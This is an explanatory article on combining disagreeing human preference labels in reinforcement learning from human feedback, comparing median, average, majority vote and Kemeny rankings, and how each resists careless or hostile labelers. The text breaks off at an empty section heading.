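# Combining conflicting human preference labels by median in reinforcement learning from human feedback

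## What happens when people disagree about which answer is better?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to work from 2011 on agents that learned from comparisons between behaviours instead of a hand-written reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as the dominant technique for bringing language models into line with human goals.

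The people who judge the answers, called labelers or annotators, often disagree. A developer with several judgments of the same two answers therefore needs an aggregation rule, which combines them into one label, reward or ranking. Majority vote and averaging are the familiar choices. Another is the median, which is the middle judgment when all of them are put in order. How useful the median is depends on what the labelers recorded and why they disagreed.

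### One comparison, from labelers to trained model

A comparison is one prompt with two answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from a public dataset, in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer covers factors to consider in 356 words. The other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal preference. Suppose two of three labelers prefer the short answer and one prefers the long one.

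Such judgments are used to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is often a copy of the language model with a new output layer. Training one takes many comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36.

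Labelers only choose between answers, so the data contain no correct scores for the network to copy. An assumption called the Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. Under it, the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A leads by one point, the probability is about 0.73, and if it leads by two, about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

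Training then looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all the comparisons in the data:

loss = −average of log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss on a comparison is close to zero when the network already scores the preferred answer far above the rejected one. When the network scores the rejected answer higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Training on each label therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the effect is strongest where the network has the order most wrong.

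In the last stage the language model trains against the reward model. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the version it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as:

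maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training, and π_ref is its starting version. E is the average over prompts and answers, KL measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, still under the Bradley-Terry assumption.

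No labeler needs to read the answers that the language model writes during this stage. The reward model gives each answer a single score in place of the labelers' judgments, so whatever it learned from the split vote on the necklace also affects how it scores answers that nobody has judged.

### What labelers record

The simplest format is the binary label, which is 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is better. The loss above uses only this label.

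A graded label also records how much better one answer is than the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a five-point scale between two answers as a typical example, and notes that some early work on language models used eight points. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so labelers can't record a tie. Labelers can also grade each answer separately. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, they score both answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtract one score from the other to get a graded preference, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

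A labeler can also report a probability, such as an 80% chance that the short answer is better. This is easy to confuse with the average label, the mean of the labels on a comparison, which for binary labels is the share of labelers who chose the first answer. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes such an average, a value between 0 and 1 computed from several raters, as an alternative to the binary label in reward model training. If two of three labelers choose the short answer, its average label is 0.67, but a single hesitant labeler might also report 0.67. The training data would contain the same number in both cases, even though the three labelers may each have been quite sure.

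### How often labelers disagree, and why

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. The experts came from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 71.4% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each query, which makes these comparisons harder than average, but this level of agreement is not unusual. Ouyang and colleagues found about 73% agreement among their labelers on everyday prompts four years earlier, and Zhang and colleagues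 count about 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref, a dataset with four labelers per comparison, as real disagreements.

Agreement rates do not show why people disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that make human judgments vary. When choosing an aggregation rule, it helps to sort the causes into slips, lack of effort or skill, deliberate distortion, and real differences in taste or values.

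The mildest disagreements come from slips, as when a labeler misreads a sentence, clicks on the wrong side, or wavers between two close answers and would choose the other one tomorrow. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by predicting a near-even split when two scores are close. Slips that favour neither side also tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this as the standard view of all disagreement. On this view, each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, and with enough labels either a majority vote or a Bradley-Terry fit comes close to that preference. Developers can also catch some errors before training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels and keeps those that differ only in judgment.

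Lack of effort or skill does more damage, because the errors it causes are often in the same direction. Tired or bored labelers take shortcuts. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people judging language models favour assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without outside help. If most labelers on a comparison share that habit, more labels of the same kind will not correct it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also describes labelers who have no preference and give a label because the task requires one.

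Which answer wins can also depend on who does the labeling. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts on 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where each group was unanimous. The two groups chose opposite answers on 9.2% of them. The results don't show that the experts were right, and some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste rather than skill.

Deliberate distortion means that a labeler misreports their judgment to change the result. For example, someone who wants a model to favor one political side could mark down every answer that leans the other way. A dishonest binary label looks exactly like an honest minority opinion, so the agreement rates above cannot show how common distortion is.

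The remaining disagreements come from real differences, for which there is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 sampled cases in each. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, as it plausibly would for the necklace. Format, such as lists and headings, played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts with two sensible readings in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some labelers may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. Some disagreements were about values. One MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other objected to the idea.

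The shares overlap because one disagreement can have several causes. They also depend on how the researchers read the answers, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently sorted a fresh sample. Still, taste and ambiguity outweigh error by enough that a different sorting would probably not reverse the order. Instructions can also shift the balance. Labelers for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to rely only on their own opinion, while other projects often give labelers a rubric.

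A developer looking at a finished dataset usually cannot tell these causes apart. Suppose 60% of the labels on a comparison favour answer A. Everyone may lean slightly towards A and choose it six times out of ten, or six people in ten may always choose A while the other four always choose B. If many anonymous labelers each give one binary label, the data look the same in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that such data cannot in general settle whether a disagreement is noise to remove or a difference to preserve. Repeating the comparison with the same labelers would help, since only people with firm views would answer consistently. Letting labelers abstain would show how many judgments do not fit a forced choice. The datasets available to researchers typically contain little beyond a prompt, some answers and a label.

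### Where the judgments get combined

Developers can combine conflicting judgments at three points. The earliest is before training starts, when they can combine the labels on each comparison. Lv and colleagues do this by majority vote, which keeps only the answer preferred by more than half of the labelers. Zhang and colleagues call majority voting standard practice. In the necklace example, the reward model would receive one label in favour of the short answer and no record that anyone disagreed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps the share of labelers who preferred each answer, but doesn't record which labelers chose which.

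Developers can also combine judgments in the training loss by treating every label as a separate training example. The necklace comparison then enters the data three times, twice with the short answer as the winner and once with the long one. Two labels push the short answer's score up relative to the long answer's, and one pushes it down. The loss on this comparison alone is lowest when the model's predicted probability that the short answer wins equals its share of the votes, two thirds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the short answer's score is then log 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than the long answer's.

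The latest point at which to combine preferences is after training a separate reward function for each labeler. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each labeler has their own reward function, although the algorithms it studies return a single one for everybody. A developer who estimated the individual functions could use each one to score any answer, including answers that the labeler never saw, and then combine the scores. Training a reward model on one person's labels alone takes a lot of data, and half of the 3,603 labelers in the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* judged 67 comparisons or fewer. A practical version would therefore probably have to share information between labelers.

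Many pipelines collect only one label per comparison, so they have no labels to combine. For most comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues collected a label from only one contractor, citing cost. Jha tried to use PRISM, a dataset built to study differences between people, but found that no two people judge the same pair because each conversation has only one participant. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a dataset in which only a small subset of the comparisons has more than one label, and discards the other comparisons.

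When each comparison has only one label, disagreement between labelers shows up across similar comparisons. For example, one labeler prefers the short answer about necklaces, and another prefers the long answer about bracelets. The reward model receives these similar comparisons with opposite labels, usually without a record of who gave each one. The loss combines them much as it would combine three labels on a single comparison, by moving the predicted probabilities towards the win rates in the data. Taking a majority vote or a median before training would change nothing, because either rule would return the comparison's only label. To use a median at that point, a developer has to pay several people to judge the same two answers.

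## How does a median differ from an average and a majority vote?

Suppose five labelers compare the same two answers, A and B, on a scale from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (A is much better). Three find A slightly better and choose the label 1. The other two find B much better and choose −3. The developer needs a single label for the comparison.

In sorted order, the labels are −3, −3, 1, 1, 1. They sum to −3, so the average is −0.6 and B comes out slightly ahead. Majority vote ignores the size of each label, so A wins by three to two. The median is the middle label, 1, so A comes out slightly ahead.

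For n labels sorted from lowest to highest, y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, the rules are:

average = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

majority vote = the answer that more than n/2 of the labels favour

median = the label in position (n + 1)/2, if n is odd

### Squared and absolute distance

The average and the median both give the point closest to the labels, but they measure closeness differently. The average minimises the sum of squared distances. To see why, write ȳ for the average and c for any other candidate:

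Σ(yᵢ − c)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − c)²

The cross term drops out because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals ȳ.

The median is the value c that minimises the sum of absolute distances to the labels yᵢ, Σ|yᵢ − c|. If c moves a small step up the scale, its distance to every label above it shrinks by that step, and its distance to every other label grows by the same amount. The total falls if more than half of the labels lie above c. The same argument applies to steps down the scale. With an odd number of labels, the middle label is the only point from which no step in either direction reduces the total.

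In the example, the absolute distances sum to 8 at the median and 9.6 at the average. The squared distances sum to 32 at the median and 19.2 at the average. Squaring gives distant labels more weight, so the two labels at −3 pull the average below zero. The median would be the same if those two labels were −1. A median can resist some bad labels for the same reason, since it doesn't depend on how far away they are.

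The average also depends on the numbers that the developer assigns to the grades. If "slightly better" counted as 2 instead of 1, the same five judgments would average zero. The median would still be "A is slightly better", because sorting uses only the order of the grades. A labeler's click doesn't show whether "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better" or one and a half times as much, so the median's independence from these numbers is an advantage on graded labels.

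### Binary labels

With binary labels and an odd number of labelers, the median is the same as the majority vote. If 1 means a labeler prefers A and 0 means they prefer B, sorting the labels puts the zeros first, so the middle label is 1 exactly when more than half of the labels are ones.

For the necklace comparison, the median and majority vote both pick the short answer. Replacing majority vote with a median on such data changes nothing, so any benefit claimed for the median there is also a benefit of majority vote.

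*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) traces a statistical argument for majority vote to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose one of two options is better, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. Then the option with more votes is more likely to be the better one. Young gives the example of 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times as probable when the majority is right as when it is wrong.

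When some people judge better than others, the best rule is a weighted majority, in which a voter who is right with probability p gets weight log(p/(1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. A weighted median, which puts the middle at half of the total weight, gives the same answer on binary labels. The weights are hard to learn because nobody has the correct answers. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) therefore estimates each annotator's probability of flipping the true preference together with the preferences themselves. The ordinary median and the ordinary majority vote don't need these estimates because they count everyone equally.

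### Even panels and ties

An even number of labels has no single middle label. Every point between the two middle labels gives the same sum of absolute distances, so the developer needs another rule to choose one. This matters for datasets such as MultiPref, whose panels of four can split two against two.

One option is the lower median, the smaller of the two middle labels, which is how Hao and Duan (2024) define the median in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. On tied binary labels it always returns 0, so the second answer wins every tie. This is harmless only if the developer shuffles the order of the answers.

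The midpoint, the average of the two middle labels, treats both answers alike. For tied binary labels it is 0.5, which is not a binary label. A developer can still use 0.5 as a target in the training loss, which is then lowest when the two answers have equal scores.

Gupta and Narayanan settle ties in their majority vote at random, which keeps the label binary. Neither answer gains an advantage over many comparisons, but each tied comparison enters the training data as if one answer had clearly won. The developer can also discard tied comparisons, which avoids false winners but removes the cases that would teach the reward model that two answers are about equally good.

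The choice of median can matter more on graded labels. For the labels 1, 1, −3 and −3, the lower median is −3, the upper median is 1 and the midpoint is −1, while the vote is tied. But if one side has more than half of the labels, both middle labels fall on that side and every version of the median favours the same answer. Using three or five labelers avoids the problem on binary labels, as long as they all submit a label.

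### Direction and strength in graded labels

In the opening example, the median and the majority vote both favoured A. They always favour the same response when the number of labelers, n, is odd and nobody answers zero, because either the positive or the negative labels must then be a majority. If the majority is positive, at most (n − 1)/2 labels are negative, so the middle label in sorted order, which is the median, is positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative majority. The average can favour the other response, as the opening example shows.

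When some labels are 0, the median can be 0 even if twice as many labelers prefer A as prefer B, as with the labels 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1. The median still cannot have the wrong sign, because a positive median requires more than half of the labels to be positive. A scale with an even number of points has no zero, so this case cannot arise there.

The median and majority vote agree on direction, but the median also gives the strength of the preference, which is the reason to prefer it. Majority vote gives the same result for the labels 1, 1, 1, −3, −3 as for 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, while the median is 1 for the first set and 3 for the second. At least half of the labelers prefer A by at least the median amount, so the median is a reasonable measure of typical strength.

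That strength describes the whole panel, and it can be much lower than the usual strength within the majority. When five labelers split three to two, the median is the mildest label on the winning side, and when they split four to one, it is the second mildest. For the labels 3, 3, 1, −1 and −1, the median is 1, even though two of the three people who prefer A strongly prefer it. Opposition therefore tends to lower the strength, but a developer cannot tell from the median label how much opposition there was. Five labels of 1 also have a median of 1, as in the opening example.

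### Reported probabilities

The same reasoning applies when labelers report the probability that A is better, except that the dividing line between A and B is one half instead of zero. Suppose three labelers report 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05. The average is 0.40, which favours B. The median is 0.55, which favours A, and a majority vote also favours A, by two to one. Hao and Duan study reports of this kind and describe averaging as current practice.

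The Bradley-Terry model converts a probability p to a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)). This conversion preserves the order of the probabilities, so if the panel has an odd number of members, a developer can take the median before or after converting and get the same difference, about 0.20 points in A's favour. The average changes depending on which step comes first. B leads by about 0.41 points if the developer averages the probabilities before converting, and by about 0.78 if the developer converts them first.

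### Rankings and majority cycles

When labelers rank several answers, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues, the rankings do not fall on a single scale, so we cannot sort them and take the middle one. We can still define the median as the ranking with the smallest total distance to the labelers' rankings, provided we can measure how far apart two rankings are.

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed such a measure in 1959. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of answers that they put in opposite order. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B are at distance 1, and a complete reversal of three answers is at distance 3. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the labelers' rankings:

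Kemeny ranking = the ranking τ that minimises d(σ₁, τ) + d(σ₂, τ) + … + d(σₙ, τ)

Here σ₁ to σₙ are the labelers' rankings and d is the distance. Since the formula adds distances without squaring them, the result is a median in the same sense as before. With only two answers, each distance is 0 or 1, and the Kemeny ranking is again the majority vote.

A median ranking minimizes the sum of its distances to the labelers' rankings, while a mean ranking minimizes the sum of the squared distances. Young compares the two on 41 voters, of whom 21 rank a, b, c; 5 rank b, c, a; 4 rank c, a, b; and 11 rank c, b, a. The median ranking is a, b, c, the exact ranking that more than half of the voters gave. The mean ranking is b, a, c. The eleven voters who put c first and a last move b above a because their opinion about c puts them far from most other voters, and squaring that distance increases their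 influence.

Young concludes that the median is the better compromise. The case against the mean is stronger for rankings than for graded labels. A label of −3 records a strong preference, but a ranking doesn't record how strong a preference is, so the mean gives those eleven voters extra weight without evidence that they care more about b and a.

A developer might try to avoid distances altogether by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers. Three labelers are enough to show what can go wrong:

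- the first ranks A, B, C
- the second ranks B, C, A
- the third ranks C, A, B

The first and third labelers prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each labeler's own preferences are consistent. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

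The Kemeny ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities. The ranking A, B, C is at distance 0 from the first labeler's ranking and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 4. By symmetry, B, C, A and C, A, B also total 4. The other three rankings total 5, so the rule leaves a three-way tie. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, therefore defines the outcome as a set of rankings, and Muravyov (2013) warns that this set can be large. The developer again needs a tie-breaking rule, even with an odd number of labelers.

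When the majorities differ in size, the choice of ranking is usually clear. Young works through an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. The Kemeny ranking is b, c, a, which agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of the pairwise votes, against 100 for the runner-up a, b, c. It reverses only the majority for a over b, the narrowest of the three. With three options, the Kemeny ranking always breaks a cycle at its narrowest majority.

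When majority preferences form cycles, the median ranking, known as the Kemeny ranking, removes them by overruling the set of majorities whose margins have the smallest sum. Ranked pairs, a related rule used by the volunteer-built dataset OpenAssistant, instead accepts majorities from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. *p-Orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) shows that both rules belong to a family in which each rule minimises the sum of the overruled margins after raising each margin to a power p. Setting p to 1 gives the Kemeny ranking, and a large enough p gives ranked pairs if no two margins are equal and none is zero.

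Young also shows that the Kemeny ranking is the most probable true ranking if labelers judge every pair independently and with the same chance of error. This assumption fits labeling mistakes better than differences in taste. It also differs from the Bradley-Terry model, in which errors are more common when two scores are close. The Kemeny ranking can therefore be justified both as an estimate of the true ranking and as a compromise between people who want different things.

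The median and the mean differ less for rankings than their names suggest. Zwicker writes each ranking as a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pair of answers, and averages the lists. The Kemeny ranking is the one whose list is closest to that average in straight-line distance. This is because two entries either match or differ by 2, so squaring the differences only rescales the count of disagreements. Binary labels behave the same way, since rounding their average to the nearer of 0 and 1 also gives the majority vote. Young's mean ranking is different because it squares each labeler's total number of disagreements.

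The table below sets out what each rule returns for each type of input.

| Input | Average | Majority vote | Median | Do median and majority coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels, odd panel | Share who prefer A | A or B | A or B | Yes |
| Binary labels, even panel | Share who prefer A | A, B or a tie | A or B; in a tie, depends on the convention | Yes, except in a tie |
| Graded labels, odd panel, no zeros | Mean strength | A or B | Middle strength | On the preferred answer; only the median gives a strength |
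| Reported probabilities, odd panel, none at 0.5 | Mean probability | A or B | Middle probability | On the preferred answer; only the median gives a probability |
| Rankings of three or more answers, odd panel | Ranking with the least total squared distance | A winner for each pair, possibly in a cycle | Kemeny ranking | Yes, unless the majorities form a cycle |

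## How well does a median resist careless or hostile labelers?

A few bad labels can do only limited damage to a median, because it does not depend on how far out the extreme labels lie. Suppose five labelers judge a comparison on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive labels favour A, and choose 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. People who answer −3 out of carelessness or malice then replace the labelers who chose 2, one at a time.

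| Labelers replaced | Labels in order | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | −3, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | −3, −3, 1, 1, 2 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | −3, −3, −3, 1, 1 | −1.4 | −3 |

Each replacement lowers the average by one point, and the second makes B the winner. The median falls from 2 to 1 and stays there while the bad labels are in the minority. Once they are the majority, the median drops to the bottom of the scale.

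The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of labels that someone must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far or, on a bounded scale, to its end. For the median of five labels it is three fifths, and for larger panels it approaches one half. For the average of n numbers with no upper or lower limit it is 1/n, because changing one number can move the average anywhere.

The median can move before it breaks down, but only within limits that the original labels set. If someone replaces k of n labels, where n is odd and k is less than n/2, then:

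original label in position (n + 1)/2 − k ≤ new median ≤ original label in position (n + 1)/2 + k

Positions are counted from the lowest label. The limits hold because replacing k labels can shift the sorted order by at most k places. In the example, the median stays between the first and fifth original labels, 1 and 2, whatever the two replacements are. Statisticians call this bounded influence, meaning that one label has a limited effect on the result however extreme it is.

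### Scales with a top and a bottom

Preference labels usually have a lowest and a highest value, which limits how far one labeler can move the average as well as the median. On a scale from −3 to 3, one labeler among n can move the average by at most 6/n, or 1.2 points in a panel of five. With binary labels the limit is 1/n, or 0.2 for the same panel. The average even has a higher breakdown point than the median on a bounded scale, since it reaches an endpoint only if every label is at that endpoint. The breakdown point is therefore a poor guide here, and a developer cares more about how many bad labels it takes to change which response wins.

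Suppose the honest labelers all prefer A, with an average strength of a, and the bad ones answer −3. The average turns negative once the share of bad labels exceeds a/(a + 3). That is a quarter if the honest labelers find A slightly better (a = 1), two fifths if a = 2, and one half if a = 3. The median turns negative only if most labels are bad, whatever the value of a. Its advantage is therefore largest when honest preferences are mild and the scale allows stronger labels, which is also when averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate.

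When honest labelers disagree, a single bad label can change which answer the median favours. For the labels 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1, the average is 1.4 and the median is 3. If one of the 3s becomes −3, the average falls to 0.2 and still favours A, but the median falls four points to −1. That is more than three times as far as one label can move the average. This shift is within the limits above because the second-lowest of the original labels is −1. Under those limits, a bad minority cannot push the median outside the range of the original labels, but when the panel is divided, that range includes labels favouring each answer.

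Binary labels are the extreme case, since the median is then the majority vote and can only be 0 or 1. One bad label has no effect on the majority vote when labelers largely agree, but it can reverse the vote when they are closely divided. If five labelers all prefer A and one of them switches, the majority vote stays at 1 and the average falls to 0.8. If they are split three to two in favor of A and one of the three switches, the majority vote falls from 1 to 0, while the average falls only from 0.6 to 0.4.

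The median helps most with numbers that have no limits, such as the scores of separate reward functions or probabilities converted to score differences. Suppose the third labeler in the earlier panel, which reported probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05, had reported 0.000001 instead. If the developer converts the reports to score differences and then averages them, B leads by about 4.4 points, because the third report converts to −13.8. That labeler could make the gap as large as they liked by adding zeros after the decimal point. Averaging the probabilities before converting limits B's lead to about 0.48 points, and the median does not change.

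### Independent mistakes and shared mistakes

Careless labelers are a milder problem than hostile ones if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each labeler picks the better answer 70% of the time, and one labeler's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that a majority is right is then:

three labelers: 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

five labelers: 0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.837

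Going from one labeler to three adds 8.4 percentage points, from three to five adds 5.3, and from five to seven adds 3.7. The same figures apply to the direction of a graded median if nobody answers zero.

Even a minority of hostile labelers can erase this gain. Suppose a fifth of a large workforce always picks the worse answer, the others are still right 70% of the time, and the developer assigns people to comparisons at random. A label is then right 56% of the time, and a panel of five is right 61.1% of the time, down from 83.7% without the hostile labelers. Hostile labelers form a majority on only 5.8% of the panels. On the other panels, the worse answer wins only if honest labelers also make mistakes. A hostile fifth can therefore do harm even though the median's breakdown point is one half.

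Mistakes that labelers share are harder to outvote than independent ones. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons have a misleading feature, such as a wrong answer in a confident tone, and each labeler is right only 30% of the time on these and 80% of the time on the rest. A single labeler is then right 70% of the time overall, a panel of three 76.0%, and a panel of five 78.6%. As the panel grows further, accuracy levels off at about 80%, because a large panel gets almost every misleading comparison wrong. Adding labelers lowers accuracy on those comparisons, from 30% with one labeler to 16% with five.

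Labelers on a panel can agree and still all be wrong. Where Jha's crowd workers and experts chose opposite answers, each group was unanimous. A mean, a median and a majority vote all return the same label for a unanimous panel, so switching between them could not have resolved the disagreement between the groups.

### Errors that lean one way

When labels are graded, labelers can all make the same error about how much better one answer is, as well as about which answer is better. If every labeler scores the longer answer one point too high, the median rises by one point, as the average does.

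A lean that only some labelers share also shifts the median. Suppose a share ε of a large panel always answers at the bottom of the scale. Half of all the labels lie below the median, and the bad ones are among them, so the median falls at this point in the distribution of the honest labels:

position among honest labels = (0.5 − ε) / (1 − ε)

If 20% of the labels are bad and all of them are too low, the median falls at the 37.5th percentile of the honest labels instead of the 50th. For normally distributed honest labels, this puts the median about 0.32 standard deviations too low, and with 40% bad labels about 0.97. Adding labelers does not reduce the shift if the share of bad labels stays the same. The median can also shift more than the average. If the bad 20% answer one standard deviation below the honest centre, the average falls by 0.2 standard deviations and the median by 0.32. The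 median limits the damage from distant labels, but it has no such advantage over the average when the bad labels are close to the good ones and all on the same side.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report this kind of lean in judgments of harm. They studied PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, so the results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

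The researchers first checked whether each person's ratings were consistent. They counted two ratings by one person as inconsistent if the items were similar but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent. These came from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differed in content, so some of the gaps were reasonable. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate for PRISM is less certain because the main analysis gives 19.9% of 683 pairs, while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives about 55% of 43,933.

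To compare people with each other, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were picked at random

A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1. The ratios formed a continuous range with no separate cluster of bad raters, and traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the variation. These ratings don't fit the usual argument for the median, which assumes a sound majority and a few bad labels.

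People below the median ratio rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt. Each panel took a majority vote on harm, with ratings above 50 counted as votes for harm. At least three of five ratings exceed 50 exactly when their median does, so the results also apply to the median. Compared with panels drawn from the full pool, the label changed for 17 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

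According to the paper's headline figure, filtering flips the label on 18.6% of prompts. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 is 11.3% and 28 is 18.7%, so the headline figure probably adds the two counts together. If so, removing the inconsistent half changed about one label in nine, rather than nearly one in five. The rate would probably be even lower on ordinary data, because the prompts in PluriHarms were deliberately chosen to divide people.

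The more consistent half may not have been right. Someone who separates mild from severe prompts within a theme gets a higher ratio than someone who rates them all near 100, though the first person may be more careful. The scale's upper limit could also explain part of the link between consistency and severity, since ratings close to 100 have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. But if the less consistent raters are too lenient, the median of a mixed panel is too lenient as well, and a larger panel from the same pool would reproduce that result more reliably.

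### The cost in precision

The median also has a price when nobody is careless or hostile. Suppose graded labels scatter around the true strength of preference with normally distributed errors of variance σ². The average of n labels has variance σ²/n. For large n the variance of the median is about:

πσ² / (2n) ≈ 1.57 σ²/n

The gap is narrower in small panels, where the median has 1.35 times the variance of the average for three labels and 1.43 times for five. A median of five labels is about as precise as an average of three and a half. The median becomes more precise than the average if large errors are common enough. Under the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the average of a large panel has twice the variance of the median. Real labels take only a few whole values, so neither result fits them exactly.

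A trimmed average is a compromise between the plain average and the median. With five labels, the developer drops the highest and lowest and averages the other three. In the opening example, this gives 1.67 with no bad labels, 1.33 with one, and −0.33 with two. Trimming therefore protects a panel of five against one bad label but not two, and it loses less precision than the median.

For binary labels the loss comes from discarding the margin of the vote. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculate it for a simplified case, in which m labelers each give a binary label to all n examples. The labelers share one linear scoring rule, and the chance of each label is a logistic function of the score. If each example is the difference between two answers' features, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. The researchers compare a model trained on every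 label with one trained on the majority label for each example. For large m and normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated direction of the scoring rule is proportional to:

all labels: 1 / (n·m)

majority labels: 1 / (n·√m)

With many labelers, the majority label on most examples is almost certain in advance, so it provides little information about the exact scoring rule. Only examples where the vote could go either way are informative, and their share shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of labelers.

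This holds if the logistic assumption is right. Otherwise, extra labels per example eventually stop helping the model that uses them all, while the majority-vote model keeps improving at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore see some practical value in majority labels when labelers' errors are hard to model well. In their tests, using all the labels gave lower classification error than majority vote on 108 photographs of two similar bird species and on 441 images that people found hard to classify. On a larger image set where over 80% of the images had unanimous labels, the two methods barely differed.

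By contrast, *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that neural networks trained on majority labels did better than networks trained on all the individual labels, at every noise level and number of repeats tried. Its explanation is that a network given many wrong labels must first learn to ignore them, which slows early training. The linear model in Cheng and colleagues' theoretical analysis does not have this problem, so their result may not fully apply to a large reward model.

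### More labels or more comparisons

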